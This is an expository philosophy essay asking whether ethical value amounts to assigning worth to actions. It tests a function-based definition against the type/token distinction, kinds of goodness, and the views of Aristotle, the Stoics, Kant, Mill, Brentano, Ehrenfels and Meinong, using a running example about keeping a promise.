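# Value in ethics: is valuing the same as assigning worth to actions?

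## The proposal and the concepts it uses

Axiology is the branch of philosophy that studies which things are good or bad, how good or bad they are, and what kinds of things can be good. The name comes from the Greek *axios*, "worthy", and dates from the decades around 1900, although philosophers have argued about the good since antiquity. "Value theory" is the other common name, but its meaning varies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) explains, some writers use it for the whole of ethics, politics and aesthetics, some for axiology alone, and some for every theoretical question about goodness, including how the good bears on what people ought to do. The subject matters, according to Thomas Hurka's essay *value theory* (2014), because advice to promote the good is useless to someone who does not know what the good is.

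Popular reference works offer a much shorter definition of value in ethics. *Value (ethics)*, an entry on Academic.ru, a website that collects dictionaries and encyclopedias, defines value as a property that represents how important something is. Both physical and abstract objects can have value, and the entry gives actions as its example of abstract objects. It describes ethical value as "treating actions themselves as abstract objects, putting value to them".

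One can write this as a function, a rule that pairs each member of one set with exactly one member of another:

V : A → W

Here A is a set of actions, W is a set of amounts of worth, and V(a) is the worth of the action a. If V(a) > V(b), then a is worth more than b. The notation brings out four separate claims inside the one sentence:

- Actions are the things that have ethical value.
- Actions are abstract objects.
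- To value an action is to assign worth to it.
- Worth comes in amounts, and one can compare any amount with any other.

A person can accept some of the four without accepting the others. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for its own sake, can measure pleasure in numbers and still deny that actions have any worth beyond the pleasure they bring. Someone else may admire brave actions but doubt that their worth comes in amounts. The notation also introduces a second sense of "value". Mathematicians call whatever a function returns its "value", so Plato's father is the value of the function "the father of" for the argument Plato. Calling him a value in this sense doesn't imply that he has any merit.

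### What might have the value

Mara has promised to drive a friend to hospital on Tuesday morning. She could instead work a shift during the same hours and give her pay to charity. Suppose she drives. Someone who approves might be approving of keeping promises in general, this drive, her motive, the friend's relief, or the fact that she kept her word. Philosophers call a thing that has value the bearer of that value, and these five possible bearers are not all the same kind of thing.

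Keeping promises is a type of action, and Mara's drive on Tuesday is a token of it. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* introduces the distinction with a note to his daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two word types and four word tokens. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who introduced the terms in 1906, described a token as a single thing or event that happens once. If Mara drives her friend again on Friday, she has done the same type of action twice, but the two drives may differ in ways that matter, such as if she is drunk on Friday.

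The type/token distinction is directly relevant to the claim that actions are abstract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001), philosophers agree about the clear cases but have no standard account of the difference between abstract and concrete objects. Numbers are abstract, if they exist, while rocks, trees and people are concrete. The usual test is that an abstract object has no location in space and causes nothing. It makes no sense, for example, to ask where the cosine function is. A stricter test, which the philosopher Miles Tucker calls orthodox, also requires that the object exist necessarily, meaning that it could not have failed to exist.

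Mara's drive is concrete by either test. It happens on particular roads, uses petrol and gets someone to a ward. Keeping promises in general is a type, and philosophers usually take types to be abstract, but some types are hard to classify. Chess is not a physical object, yet it seems natural to say that people invented it, that it reached Persia from India in the seventh century and that its rules have changed since. Giving one's pay to charity looks similar, since nobody could have done it before there were wages. The result of the strict test depends on whether the type already existed before anyone did it.

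The popular definition therefore needs repair. One option is to let A contain only act-types, but that leaves out the particular thing Mara did. Another is to read "abstract" in an older sense. Locke thought that people form abstract ideas by leaving out distinguishing detail, as when someone looks at snow, milk and paper and attends only to their whiteness. In this sense, treating Mara's drive as an abstract object means considering it only as the keeping of a promise and ignoring the route, the weather and the car. The drive itself can still be concrete, because the abstraction lies in how someone describes it. The word "treating" allows for this reading, though the phrase "abstract objects" suggests that the actions themselves are abstract.

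A state of affairs is a way things could be, such as Mara's keeping her promise. It obtains if things are that way. A fact is a state of affairs that obtains, although some authors use "fact" and "state of affairs" interchangeably and others take facts to be concrete parts of the world. States of affairs differ from thoughts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *States of Affairs* describes as what sentences express and what people believe. The thought that Mara kept her promise is true or false, rather than obtaining or failing to obtain.

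This matters most before Mara has decided. On Monday night she has neither made the drive nor worked the shift, and on Tuesday she will do at most one of them, but she can already compare the two states of affairs, her driving and her working, and ask which would be better. Philosophers disagree about whether the one that never obtains has any value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), Roderick Chisholm would ascribe value even to everyone's being happy, which does not obtain, while W. D. Ross would ascribe it only to states of affairs that do.

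### Having value, valuing, and the chain of reasons

Value is something a thing has, while valuing is something a person does or an attitude a person takes. People have valued worthless things, and most philosophers allow that something could be good without anyone noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates questions about value from questions about evaluation, or what goes on when someone calls a thing good. The distinction holds even on the view that such remarks express feelings and are neither true nor false, because a person who holds that view still has to decide what to call good for its own sake and what to call good as a means.

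The word "assigning" is ambiguous. A surveyor who assigns a height to a hill records the height it already had, while a shopkeeper who assigns a price to a loaf creates that price. When a mathematician writes that V assigns 7 to an action, the function pairs the two without anyone needing to have done anything. The definition could mean any of these, but the worth of Mara's drive depends on someone's act of valuing it only in the shopkeeper's sense.

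Valuing also comes in at least two forms. Mara may value her car because it gets her places, and value her friend for no further reason. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, argues that a "conative-volitional" feature separates the two attitudes, so the difference lies in what the person wants and wills. A number alone would not capture this difference, because Mara could give her car and her friend the same score.

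Value has a matching distinction between final value, which a thing has for its own sake, and instrumental value, which it has as a means to something else. The traditional way to find final value is to keep asking why something is good. Mara's driving is good because it gets her friend to the hospital, which is good because a doctor can treat the friend there, which is good because the pain stops. Asked why that is good, many people would answer that it just is, and the questions end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same method to helping people in need and concludes that if one thing gets its goodness from another, and that from a third, the chain must end in something that doesn't get its goodness from anything else.

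Monroe Beardsley rejected this demonstration. He held that all value is extrinsic, value that a thing has only through its relation to something else, and he argued that even if something were good for its own sake nobody could know it, so that the notion could play no part in reasoning about value. The obvious reply is that not knowing whether anything has final value leaves open whether anything does. That rescues the concept, though it does not supply the knowledge that Beardsley said was missing. (Many authors write "intrinsic value" for what is here final value; Christine Korsgaard separated the two in 1983.)

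How informative the function V is depends on where the chain stops. If it stops at the end of the pain, the drive is good only because of what it leads to. Had a doctor come to the house and brought the same relief, there would have been just as much good in the world. V(drive) would then only reflect the value of something that is not an action. But a person might stop sooner and say that Mara's drive is good because she promised, and keeping one's word just is good. Here the drive does not cause the promise-keeping but amounts to it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this sort of value constitutive. Someone who stops there thinks that an action can have final value, and so needs V to represent the value of the action itself.

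In a second sense, a thing can be good "because of" something that is not itself a further good. Most philosophers hold that whatever has value has it in virtue of features that are not themselves evaluative. Relief, for example, is good because of how it feels. So the end of the pain can have final value, which it gets from no other valuable thing, and still have that value because of its non-evaluative features. This constrains the function V. If N(a) stands for all the non-evaluative features of an action a, including its circumstances and effects, then V(a) = V(b) whenever N(a) = N(b). Two drives that are alike in every other way cannot differ in worth alone. If a is instead an act-type, such as keeping promises in general, it has no particular motive, friend or effects. Anyone who thinks that those features help to determine the worth of an action will therefore find too little in the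 type to determine its worth.

### Kinds of goodness and amounts of it

"Good" has several uses, and the popular definition needs to specify which one it measures. It can be good that Mara drives, which is a claim about how things go overall. Her driving can be good for the friend. The drive can also be good of its kind, as a sharp knife is a good knife and a nimble thief is a good thief. Something can be good in one of these ways without being good in the others. A villain's good health is good for him, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one might still think it bad that he is healthy. Peter Geach denied that anything is good except as a member of some kind.

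"Good action" can belong to either the first use or the last, and the two are easy to confuse. Consequentialists hold that a person ought always to do whatever would make things go best. An opponent of consequentialism can still agree that everyone should do the best action available. A can opener is good because of how it opens cans, regardless of its effect on the world, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the standards for a good action might work in the same way. If V ranks actions as actions, the drive can rank highest even if the charity would have done more good with the money, but the shift may rank highest if V ranks actions by how things go overall.

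Ranking actions also differs from requiring them. Evaluative terms such as "good", "bad" and "better" concern how good something is, while deontic terms such as "right", "wrong" and "ought" concern whether an act is required, permitted or forbidden. Hurka's *value theory* gives the examples that keeping promises is right and lying wrong, whereas pleasure is good and pain evil. Pleasure and pain are not actions, so they cannot be right or wrong, but they can have positive or negative value. This is awkward for a definition that gives ethical value only to actions, because the friend's relief would then have none. V alone also does not determine what Mara must do. She might be required to make the drive even though the shift is better. Deriving a requirement from V takes a further rule, such as that one must always choose the action with the highest value. Some philosophers explain the deontic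 by the evaluative in this way, while others explain what is good by what people ought to favour.

The claim that worth comes in amounts rests on an analogy with height. One person is taller than another if she has more height, and perhaps one thing is better than another if it has more value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this pattern holds everywhere. One can opener is better than another, but it is hard to believe that the better one has more of a quantity called can-opener value. General claims raise a further problem. If pleasure and knowledge are both good, asking which is better makes little sense until someone says how much of each. The same seems true of "keeping promises is good" and "giving to charity is good", which is another difficulty for a function that takes act-types as its arguments.

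Things can be compared without being measured in amounts. An ordinal scale gives only an order, as an arm-wrestling contest does for strength. A ratio scale, like the one for mass, has a fixed zero, so one thing can be said to have twice as much as another. Ross came to think that virtue and pleasure could not share a scale, because enough pleasure would then outweigh a little virtue, which he found incredible. His reason counts against a shared ratio scale but not against an ordinal one, and he seems to have ranked any amount of virtue above any amount of pleasure. Academic.ru's account requires more than an order, because it allows that an action of relatively low value may count as "bad", and an order alone does not fix the point at which less good becomes bad.

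Some pairs of actions may not even be rankable. If W is the set of real numbers, then for any two actions, either one is worth more or they are worth the same. But Rodin does not seem a better artist than Mozart, or a worse one, or exactly as good. The difference between sculpture and music does not explain this, because Rodin is plainly a better artist than Salieri, who was also a composer. These examples compare artists as artists, so they do not prove that the same thing happens when we ask which of two actions would be better, but it might. If keeping her word to a friend is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as funding a charity, then no pair of numbers correctly represents Mara's choice, however carefully she weighs it.

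## Where earlier ethics located the worth of an action: Aristotle, the Stoics, Kant and Mill

Aristotle, the Stoics, Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill all wrote before axiology was a discipline, and they seldom ask outright what bears value. We can infer their views from their examples, many of which describe people doing the same outward deed in different ways or for different reasons. Suppose Nils, like Mara, has promised to drive a friend to hospital on Tuesday. He too turns up on time, but because his friend is rich and may be grateful.

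### Making something and acting well

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (fourth century BC), Aristotle says that every action aims at some good. Some of these goods are activities, and others are products separate from the activities that produce them. Shipbuilding aims at a ship and medicine at health, and in such cases Aristotle thinks the product is better than the activity. The worth of sawing and planing comes from the ship, so a shipwright who could get the same ship with half the sawing would lose nothing of value.

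In Book VI, *The Intellectual Virtues*, Aristotle separates making from acting. Making has an end beyond itself, whereas good action is its own end. If all action were like making, V would measure only the worth of something other than the action. Aristotle supports the distinction by comparing mistakes. In a skill, someone who errs on purpose is preferable to someone who can't help it, since a grammarian who misspells a word as a joke still knows how to spell. But doing wrong on purpose doesn't make someone any better at living.

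Most good actions also produce something, which makes it difficult to separate acting from making. Mara's drive gets her friend to a ward, and repaying a debt leaves the creditor with money. It seems more plausible that a single event can count as both acting and making than that it must be one or the other, although Aristotle writes that action is not production, nor production action. The drive gets its worth from the arrival when it is described as a way of getting someone to hospital, and an ambulance would have done as well. Described as keeping a promise, the drive is its own end, and an ambulance could not have kept the promise for Mara. On this view, the drive has final value under only one of its descriptions, which gives some support to reading "abstract" in Locke's sense.

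The Stoics, a school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, went further and held that the goodness of an action does not depend on its success at all. Cicero's *De Finibus* (1931 translation) gives one of the fullest surviving accounts of their ethics, in a dialogue where the Roman statesman Cato speaks for the school. Cato compares a good life to archery. The archer does everything he can to hit the target, but his ultimate end is to do all he can to aim straight. Hitting the target is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". Cato also says that wisdom is more like dancing than navigation, because the exercise of a dancer's art is already its end. An act that comes from virtue is right from the moment it begins. On this view, if Mara is wise and her car breaks down halfway, she has acted as well as if she had arrived.

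### Worth that is not goodness

The Stoics made a technical term of *axia*, the Greek word for worth, which shares a root with "axiology". According to Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 translation), their standard division of ethics included a single topic "of primary value and of actions". Diogenes reports three senses of *axia*. The first is any contribution to a harmonious life, which every good makes. The second is the indirect help that things like wealth and health give towards living naturally. The third is the rate that an expert appraiser would set, as when wheat is exchanged for so much barley with a mule thrown in.

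The second sense allows for worth without goodness, because the Stoics held that only virtue and what shares in it are good. They argued that the good by nature benefits and never harms, just as heat by nature warms and never cools. Wealth and health can do both, depending on how someone uses them, so neither is good. (The Stoic Posidonius disagreed and counted them as goods.) The Stoics called such things "indifferent", but thought people could still have reason to care about them. Nobody has reason to care whether the number of hairs on their head is odd or even, which is indifferent in a stronger sense. Health is a "preferred" indifferent, which people have good grounds to choose over illness. Zeno took the term "preferred" from court life, where people speak of officials, but never the king, as promoted.

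One Stoic, Aristo, rejected this ranking and treated everything except virtue and vice as equal. Cato replies that this would throw life into confusion, since a wise person would have nothing to choose between. This is why the Stoics needed a notion of worth as well as goodness. Wise people choose between food and hunger or health and illness every day, and they could not choose well if those things had no worth.

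The Stoics treated the worth of preferred things, such as health, differently from the worth of virtue. Health is worth more the longer it lasts, but Cato argues that the worth of virtue is a matter of kind, not degree. Wisdom with health is no better than wisdom alone. By the same reasoning, all goods are equal and so are all wrongs. Diogenes Laertius reports the Stoic comparison that a man one furlong from the Egyptian city of Canopus is no more in it than a man a hundred furlongs away. A Stoic would therefore want two functions where the popular definition has one. The first would assign amounts of worth to preferred things, and the second would label actions only good, bad or neither, with no way to convert between the two.

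Cato does not always keep goodness separate from the value of things like health. He says that virtue eclipses bodily advantages as the sun does a lamp, or as the Aegean swallows a drop of honey. But a drop of honey makes the sea very slightly sweeter, so the image suggests that health adds a little goodness, too little to notice, whereas the Stoics held that it adds none. His example of the shoe matches the doctrine better. If the merit of a shoe is to fit the foot, a large pile of shoes has no more of that merit than a single pair.

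### The same deed, done differently

Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts. An obvious objection is that anyone who does just acts is just already, in the way that anyone who writes grammatically knows grammar. Aristotle replies first that the comparison fails even for grammar, because people sometimes write a correct sentence by luck or at someone else's prompting. He then points out a difference between virtues and skills. The products of a skill have their excellence in themselves. If a table is sturdy, it does not matter what the carpenter was thinking. To act justly, by contrast, a person has to meet three conditions:

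- She knows what she is doing.
- She chooses the act, and chooses it for itself.
- The act comes from a firm and settled character.

Nils meets the first condition but not the second. Mara may meet the second, but one drive can't show whether she meets the third.

It is less clear whether Nils's drive is a just act. In F. H. Peters's translation, Aristotle calls an act just when it is such as a just person would do, and the drive meets that test. In another translation, *Moral Virtue*, he calls an act just when someone does it as a just person would, which would exclude the drive. The next sentence favours Peters's version, because in it Aristotle adds that doing such acts isn't enough to make someone just unless the person also does them as just people do. That addition would be redundant if only acts done in that way counted as just. So Aristotle assesses the drive twice, once for what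 Nils does and once for how he does it. The first assessment applies to the type of act, and on it Mara and Nils are equal. They differ on the second, which Aristotle thinks all-important for virtue.

The Stoics drew a similar distinction between appropriate acts and right acts. An appropriate act, or *kathēkon*, is one for which a person can give a reasonable defence after doing it. Honouring one's parents is appropriate, neglecting them is contrary to what is appropriate, and picking up a twig is neither. A right act, or *katorthōma*, is an appropriate act performed perfectly. In *De Officiis*, Cicero calls the two "mean" and "absolute" duty. Cato's example in the dialogue is returning property left in one's keeping, which is an appropriate act and becomes a right one when done on principle. An onlooker might see no difference, but only the right act is good, while the merely appropriate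 one is neither good nor bad.

The Stoics gave the outward deed less credit than Aristotle did. Cato says that a right act contains all the factors of virtue, so only a wise person can perform one, and the Stoics thought wise people were extremely rare. Both the wise and the foolish can perform appropriate acts. So nearly every act of keeping a promise, probably including Mara's, has been neither good nor bad, though still the reasonable thing to do.

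Kant draws the distinction by motive alone. For an act to be morally good, he writes in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), "it is not enough that it conform to" the moral law, because the person must also do it for the sake of the law. His best-known example is a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fixed price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. Honesty is the shopkeeper's duty, but he is honest because a reputation for fairness is good for trade. His conduct therefore conforms to duty but has no moral worth. Kant considers this conformity accidental, since the same self-interest would lead to cheating wherever cheating was more profitable. Nils is in the same position, because a poorer friend might have waited at the kerb.

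Kant also denied true moral worth to acts done from sympathy. He describes a man who enjoys spreading happiness and helps people with no thought of gain. Kant thinks this deserves praise and encouragement but lacks moral worth. If grief then deadens the man's sympathy and he still helps someone, purely because he ought to, his act has moral worth for the first time. Many readers have objected that this ranks grudging help above warm help. The usual defence is that Kant removes the sympathy to isolate the motive of duty, because it is hard to tell which motive produced an act when both favour it. On this view, an act can have moral worth even if the person enjoys it, so long as duty alone would have been enough to move them. Kant still differs from Aristotle, however. Someone who has a settled character, knows what she is doing and chooses to help for its own sake seems to meet all three of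 Aristotle's conditions, but Kant would find no moral worth in her act if she were moved by affection.

These cases rest on Kant's claim that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, courage and wealth can all make a bad person more dangerous. The Stoics had used almost the same argument against calling health and wealth good, but they counted courage as a virtue, so Kant's list of things that can be misused is longer than theirs. Like them, he thought that worth doesn't depend on success. A good will that achieved nothing, despite every effort, would still have its full worth, like a jewel that shines by its own light. The moral worth of an action depends on its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, and not on its result.

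### Price and dignity

Kant's distinction between price and dignity bears on whether worth comes in amounts. A thing has a price if something else can replace it as its equivalent, and dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent. Skill and hard work have a market price, and wit has a price that depends on people's taste for it. Morality has dignity, and so does humanity so far as it is capable of morality. Keeping promises from principle is one of Kant's examples of this inner worth.

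The Stoic appraiser who trades wheat for barley deals only in prices. The popular definition assumes that moral worth works in the same way, at least if W is the set of real numbers and worth adds up. Suppose that keeping a promise is worth 1,000 and that each pound Mara could give to charity is worth 1. Then giving a thousand pounds is worth as much as keeping the promise. If the promise were worth a million, she would only need to give more pounds, because some multiple of any positive number will equal or exceed any larger one. So to say that something has dignity is to deny that it belongs anywhere on this scale, however high. Kant claims that no amount of anything else can make up for the loss of what has dignity. He does not conclude that people can never compare actions that involve promises.

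### Mill's division between the act and the agent

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill argued by contrast that the motive has nothing to do with the morality of an action, though it has much to do with the worth of the agent. He was answering critics who complained that his theory was too demanding, because nobody can always act from concern for the general happiness. Mill replied that they had confused the rule of action with the motive for it. Someone who saves a fellow creature from drowning does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or hopes for payment. On this view Mara and Nils have acted equally well, but Mara is the better person. W. D. Ross later gave motives a different role, as the source of an act's moral goodness.

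The clergyman John Llewelyn Davies challenged Mill with a case in which a man jumps into the sea to escape a tyrant, and the tyrant rescues him in order to torture him. In a note to the 1864 edition, Mill replied that the tyrant did not do what is morally right, and that utilitarianism does not imply otherwise. The rescue was only the first step of a longer act, which was far worse than leaving the man to drown. Mill distinguished the intention, what a person wills to do, from the motive, the feeling that makes him will it. He held that the morality of an action depends entirely on the intention, so the motive affects it only if it changes the act.

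The reply works only if one can distinguish an intention from a motive. Like the rescuer who plans torture, the paid rescuer has a further aim, so one could describe his act as rescuing a man and then collecting a fee. Mill can accept this description, since rescuing someone for a fee is still good, whereas rescuing him for torture is not. But Mill then counts some of the agent's purposes as part of the act, so the two rescues no longer belong to the same relevant type, although they may look identical for the first few minutes.

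Mill also changed the account of where a chain of reasons ends. He was a hedonist and held that only happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is desirable as an end. Money, for example, is a means, worth only what it will buy. Yet people come to want money for itself, and some want to have it more than they want to spend it. Mill thought this happens because money has become part of their happiness. People may likewise first value virtue because it leads to pleasure or protects them from pain, and later want it for its own sake. Mill thought this was fortunate, since loving virtue makes people useful to others, while loving money often does not.

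If keeping her word has become part of Mara's happiness, her drive is part of that happiness and no longer only a means to it, much as Aristotle's good action is its own end. The resemblance is limited, because on Mill's account the drive has this role as a result of Mara's history, and for someone who never learned to care about promises it would be a mere means. Mill's theory also faces a problem. If anything a person wants for its own sake thereby becomes part of her happiness, the claim that people want only happiness as an end has very little content. Mill answers that people want virtue for itself because being aware of having it is a pleasure, or being aware of lacking it is a pain. That keeps him a hedonist, but it suggests that the final value lies in the pleasant awareness and no longer in the action.

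### A function on act-types

Mara and Nils each drive a friend to hospital as promised. A function that assigns worth only to types of action gives both drives the same worth, but for Aristotle, the Stoics and Kant they can differ in the respect that matters most.

One repair is to make the types narrower. Cato does this when he adds "on principle" to the return of property, and Kant's maxims would also work, since many people can act on the same principle. The function then takes two inputs, V(t, r), where r is the person's reason for acting. Narrower types are still types, so the ranked actions can remain abstract objects, as the popular definition requires. But "keeping promises" now has no worth of its own until someone specifies why the person keeps them. Aristotle would need a third input for character, and a type that includes someone's whole character comes close to describing one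 person.

Mill's solution is to use two functions, one for the act and one for the agent. This suits the popular definition best, provided that types of action are defined partly by what people intend. Even then, two rescues with the same intention may turn out differently, if one of the rescued men goes on to commit a murder. Mill calls actions right in proportion as they *tend* to promote happiness, and a type of action can have a good tendency even if some instances end badly. V would then measure how acts of that type usually turn out, and the worth of a particular rescue might be higher or lower.

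The functions also differ in how much a person must know to use them. Applying Mill's function to Nils requires knowing what he set out to do and what usually comes of it. Applying Kant's requires knowing his real motive, and Kant doubted that anyone can be certain of a motive, even their own.

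## Valuing as an attitude with an object, 1889 to 1926

Towards the end of the nineteenth century, philosophers in Austria and Germany began to study value in general, partly because of economics. In 1871 the Viennese economist Carl Menger argued that the value of goods is the importance people attach to them for satisfying needs, not something the goods contain. Smith, in *The Theory of Value of Christian von Ehrenfels*, describes how several pupils of the philosopher Franz Brentano admired the economists' rigour and wanted a theory that covered every kind of value. One of them, Christian von Ehrenfels, complained that ethics had hardly advanced since the Greeks. He also thought Menger's account was too narrow, because people value things like a lock of their mother's hair for reasons unrelated to economics.

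The name "axiology" came a little later. The French philosopher Paul Lapie wrote of *axiologie* in *Logique de la volonté* (1902), the German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann published a *Grundriss der Axiologie* ("Outline of Axiology") in 1908, and the American Wilbur Urban used the word in English in *Valuation* (1909). By then the field had disputes that outsiders found hard to follow. In *The Definition of Value* (1914), Ralph Barton Perry told American philosophers that they could scarcely expect to benefit from joining the dispute between Ehrenfels and Alexius Meinong, another of Brentano's pupils, and offered them a classification of definitions instead.

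Brentano and his pupils started from the act of valuing rather than from a list of good things. Brentano had taught that every mental act has an object, so anyone who hears or loves must hear or love something. His pupils and he could therefore ask what exactly someone values when they value Mara's drive, and whether the drive's value comes from the attitude or from the object.

### Brentano's correct love

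In January 1889 Brentano lectured to the Vienna Law Society on whether any moral law holds independently of church, state and custom. The jurist Rudolf von Jhering had told the same society that none does. In the published lecture, *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (English translation 1902), Brentano agrees that nobody is born with moral principles but denies that this rules out such a law, because nobody is born knowing Pythagoras's theorem either, and it still holds for every thinking being.

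Brentano's argument relies on a division of mental acts into three classes. A person can simply have an idea of rain, make a judgement by believing or denying that it is raining, or love or hate the rain, in a wide sense that runs from mild liking to acts of will. Belief and denial are opposites, as are love and hate, but ideas have no opposites of this kind. He held that in each such pair one attitude is right and the other wrong. It is right to believe what is true, and likewise right to love what is good. Rabinowicz (2013), in *Value*, quotes Brentano's definition of the good as "that which can be loved with a love that is correct". By the same pattern, a thing is bad if it is correct to hate it, and indifferent if neither love nor hate is correct.

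People often love things that do not deserve it, so Brentano needed to explain how anyone can tell when love is correct. He again used judgement as his model. People hold many beliefs blindly, from habit or instinct. Other beliefs are self-evident, such as the belief that nothing can both be and not be, and anyone who understands them sees that they are right. Brentano thought liking can be blind in the same way. If another species hated the tastes we enjoy, we would not call it mistaken. But if it loved error for its own sake and hated insight, we would call its feelings perverse. He believed that when we love knowledge, we experience the love itself as correct, and that we get the concept of the good from this experience.

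The analogy is weakest here, because someone who denies a self-evident truth of logic contradicts himself, but a person who hates knowledge need not. A sense that one's love is correct might also come from upbringing. Mara may experience her love of promise-keeping as correct, while her friend has the same experience in loving only the relief that promises bring. Brentano could say that one of them misreads her experience, but he gives them no independent way to find out which. As Ehrenfels summarised the view, we discover whether a thing is worthy by examining our own mental act, not the thing.

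The English philosopher G. E. Moore raised a different objection. In his 1903 review of *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, he praised Brentano for seeing that no ethical truth of this basic kind depends on anyone's having a feeling. But Moore denied that "worthy of love" is what "good in itself" means, since he thought that nobody could analyse that concept. Baldwin (1999), in *La valeur intrinsèque chez Brentano et Moore*, describes this as a disagreement about metaphysics, because Moore took value to be something real and abstract, while Brentano explained it through correct love. (Brentano's definition is an early form of what philosophers now call the fitting-attitude analysis.)

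Brentano's account of "better" is also relevant to whether worth comes in amounts. One might expect a better thing to deserve more intense love. Brentano said instead that one thing is better than another if it is correct to prefer it, and preferring is an attitude towards two things at once. He thought we can recognise a correct preference in a few kinds of case:

- We rightly prefer something good to something bad.
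- We rightly prefer the existence of a good thing to its absence.
- We rightly prefer two goods together to either one alone.

None of these rules ranks Mara's promise against her gift to charity, since both are good and neither includes the other. Brentano accepted that some comparisons have no solution. Correct preference as he describes it therefore leaves some pairs unranked, whereas the function V ranks every pair if W is the set of real numbers.

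### Desire or feeling

Ehrenfels gave up the idea of correct love. In *System der Werttheorie* (1897–98), he asked whether people desire things because the things are valuable, or whether things are valuable because people desire them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Christian von Ehrenfels*, he concluded that we ascribe value to objects because we desire them. Ordinary language favours the first answer, which treats value as a property of objects, but Ehrenfels could find no such property in the world and called it mystical.

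Ehrenfels denied that people desire only their own pleasure, although his account sounds like hedonism. Someone who wants to sit down usually thinks about sitting, not about how it will feel. Someone may also wish that the Spanish Inquisition had never happened, although she would not have been there to enjoy its absence. Ehrenfels did think that striving for something always makes a person happier than she would otherwise have been, but this gain in happiness accompanies her desire and is not what she desires.

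Ehrenfels revised his account because people also value what they already have. Mara values the car in her drive, but she cannot desire to own it because she already does. On the revised account, a thing has value for someone if she desires it, or would desire it if she were not convinced that it exists. The stronger the actual or hypothetical desire, the greater the value. On this account value is a relation between a person and an object, though language makes it look like a property of the object alone. Ehrenfels also argued that if value were a property of the Norman victory in 1066, it would have ended when the victory did, yet the victory can still have value for someone in France today.

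The account also implies that the numbers in V represent only how strongly a person desires one thing relative to another. Ehrenfels imagined two people with the same dispositions, except that one feels everything one and a half times as intensely. They would make the same choice in every situation, and he concluded that they value things identically. Multiplying every number in V by 1.5 would therefore change nothing. This makes it difficult to compare one person's numbers with someone else's. If one man would give his life and fortune for a cause and another only an old raincoat, we can reasonably infer that the first values it more, but only because most people value their lives about equally.

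Meinong agreed that value depends on attitudes, but he put feeling before desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his early theory held that things have value because we respond to them with feelings, and that we desire them because they have value for us. This theory can easily explain why Mara values her car, because she can be glad to have it without wanting to get it. Brentano had put feeling and desire in one class, so he did not have to choose between them.

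For Meinong, to judge that a thing has value is to judge that it can arouse appreciation in a person who has normal dispositions, knows the relevant facts and is in suitable circumstances. Moral value depends on the feelings of the community and ultimately of humanity. If Mara stopped caring about promises, her drive might lose its value for her, but it would keep its moral value. Even so, Vendrell Ferran quotes Meinong as saying that values arise and vanish as the dispositions of the people concerned do. Meinong also held that the feelings themselves cannot be mistaken. If Mara is glad that her friend reached the hospital when he actually went to the pub, the error is in her belief.

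Despite their quarrel, Ehrenfels and Meinong gave similar accounts of what valuing is about. For Ehrenfels, someone who desires a thing always desires that it exist, that they have it, or that something not get in the way. For Meinong, a value-feeling is a response to something a person believes to be so. On both accounts, Mara values an action's happening rather than the bare action.

### Acts and omissions

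People who value a thing's existence may also care about its non-existence. Juruś (1994), comparing Meinong and Roderick Chisholm in *Pojęcia wartościujące i deontyczne u A. Meinonga i R. Chisholma*, quotes Meinong's remark that an object's value is a function of how intensely people feel about both. The two intensities can be very different. Most people feel little joy at having clean tap water but would be very distressed to lose it. A measure based only on their joy at having it would greatly underestimate its value.

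In his 1894 book on value theory, Meinong applied the same thought to moral action. He began from the difference between heroes and people who merely do their jobs or keep their promises. His hero was Arnold von Winkelried, who according to Swiss legend threw himself onto the enemy's pikes to open a path for his comrades. All these people act well, but Winkelried's act is worth more. Meinong sorted actions into four classes, from best to worst:

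- **Meritorious**: Winkelried's sacrifice, or stepping aside so that a business rival can make a profit.
- **Correct**: keeping a promise, or a doctor's attending a patient who has sent for her.
- **Allowable**: making a profit at the rival's expense.
- **Censurable**: the doctor's ignoring the call because she would rather enjoy herself.

Meritorious and correct acts are good and the others are bad, although Meinong hesitated to use so strong a word for what is merely allowable. The duty to do a good act weakens as its worth increases, so nobody is obliged to sacrifice himself as Winkelried did, while the prohibition on a bad act strengthens as the act gets worse. Meinong added a law of omission, under which omitting a correct act is censurable but omitting a meritorious one is only allowable.

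Suppose, for illustration, that the four classes have the values 3, 1, −1 and −3. Mara's drive is correct because she promised, so it scores 1, and staying at home would score −3. If she had promised nothing and gave up a day's pay to drive a stranger, her drive would be meritorious and score 3, while staying at home would score −1. Driving is 4 points better than staying at home in both cases, but the promise lowers both scores by 2. A scale that only ranked driving above staying at home would not show this effect. Reversing the sign of an act's score also gives the wrong score for its omission.

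Chisholm objected that the classes do not match amounts of worth. Lending someone a book is a kindness that goes beyond duty, but it hardly seems better than saving a life one has a duty to save. Meinong's ranking looks plausible in Winkelried's case because his act is optional and has enormous worth, but a small favour can be optional and have little worth.

### Objectives and the perception of value

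Meinong called what people judge or assume an "objective", which is roughly a state of affairs. If someone judges that the golden mountain does not exist, the objective is that the mountain does not exist, not the mountain itself. W. D. Ross later borrowed the word when he discussed what bears value. Objectives are ideal, which for Meinong means that they can "subsist" but never exist as rocks do. An objective that subsists is a fact. Mara's drive exists because it is an event, but the objective that Mara kept her promise can only subsist.

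Meinong used objectives, together with his account of feeling, to define the good. A state of affairs is good in itself if joy is the right response to its obtaining and sorrow the right response to its not obtaining. Juruś sets out an awkward consequence of this definition. If *p* is good, sorrow is the right response to its not obtaining. But for *p* not to obtain is for not-*p* to obtain, so sorrow is also the right response to not-*p*, which makes not-*p* bad. The negation of every good state of affairs is therefore bad, and by similar reasoning the negation of every bad one is good.

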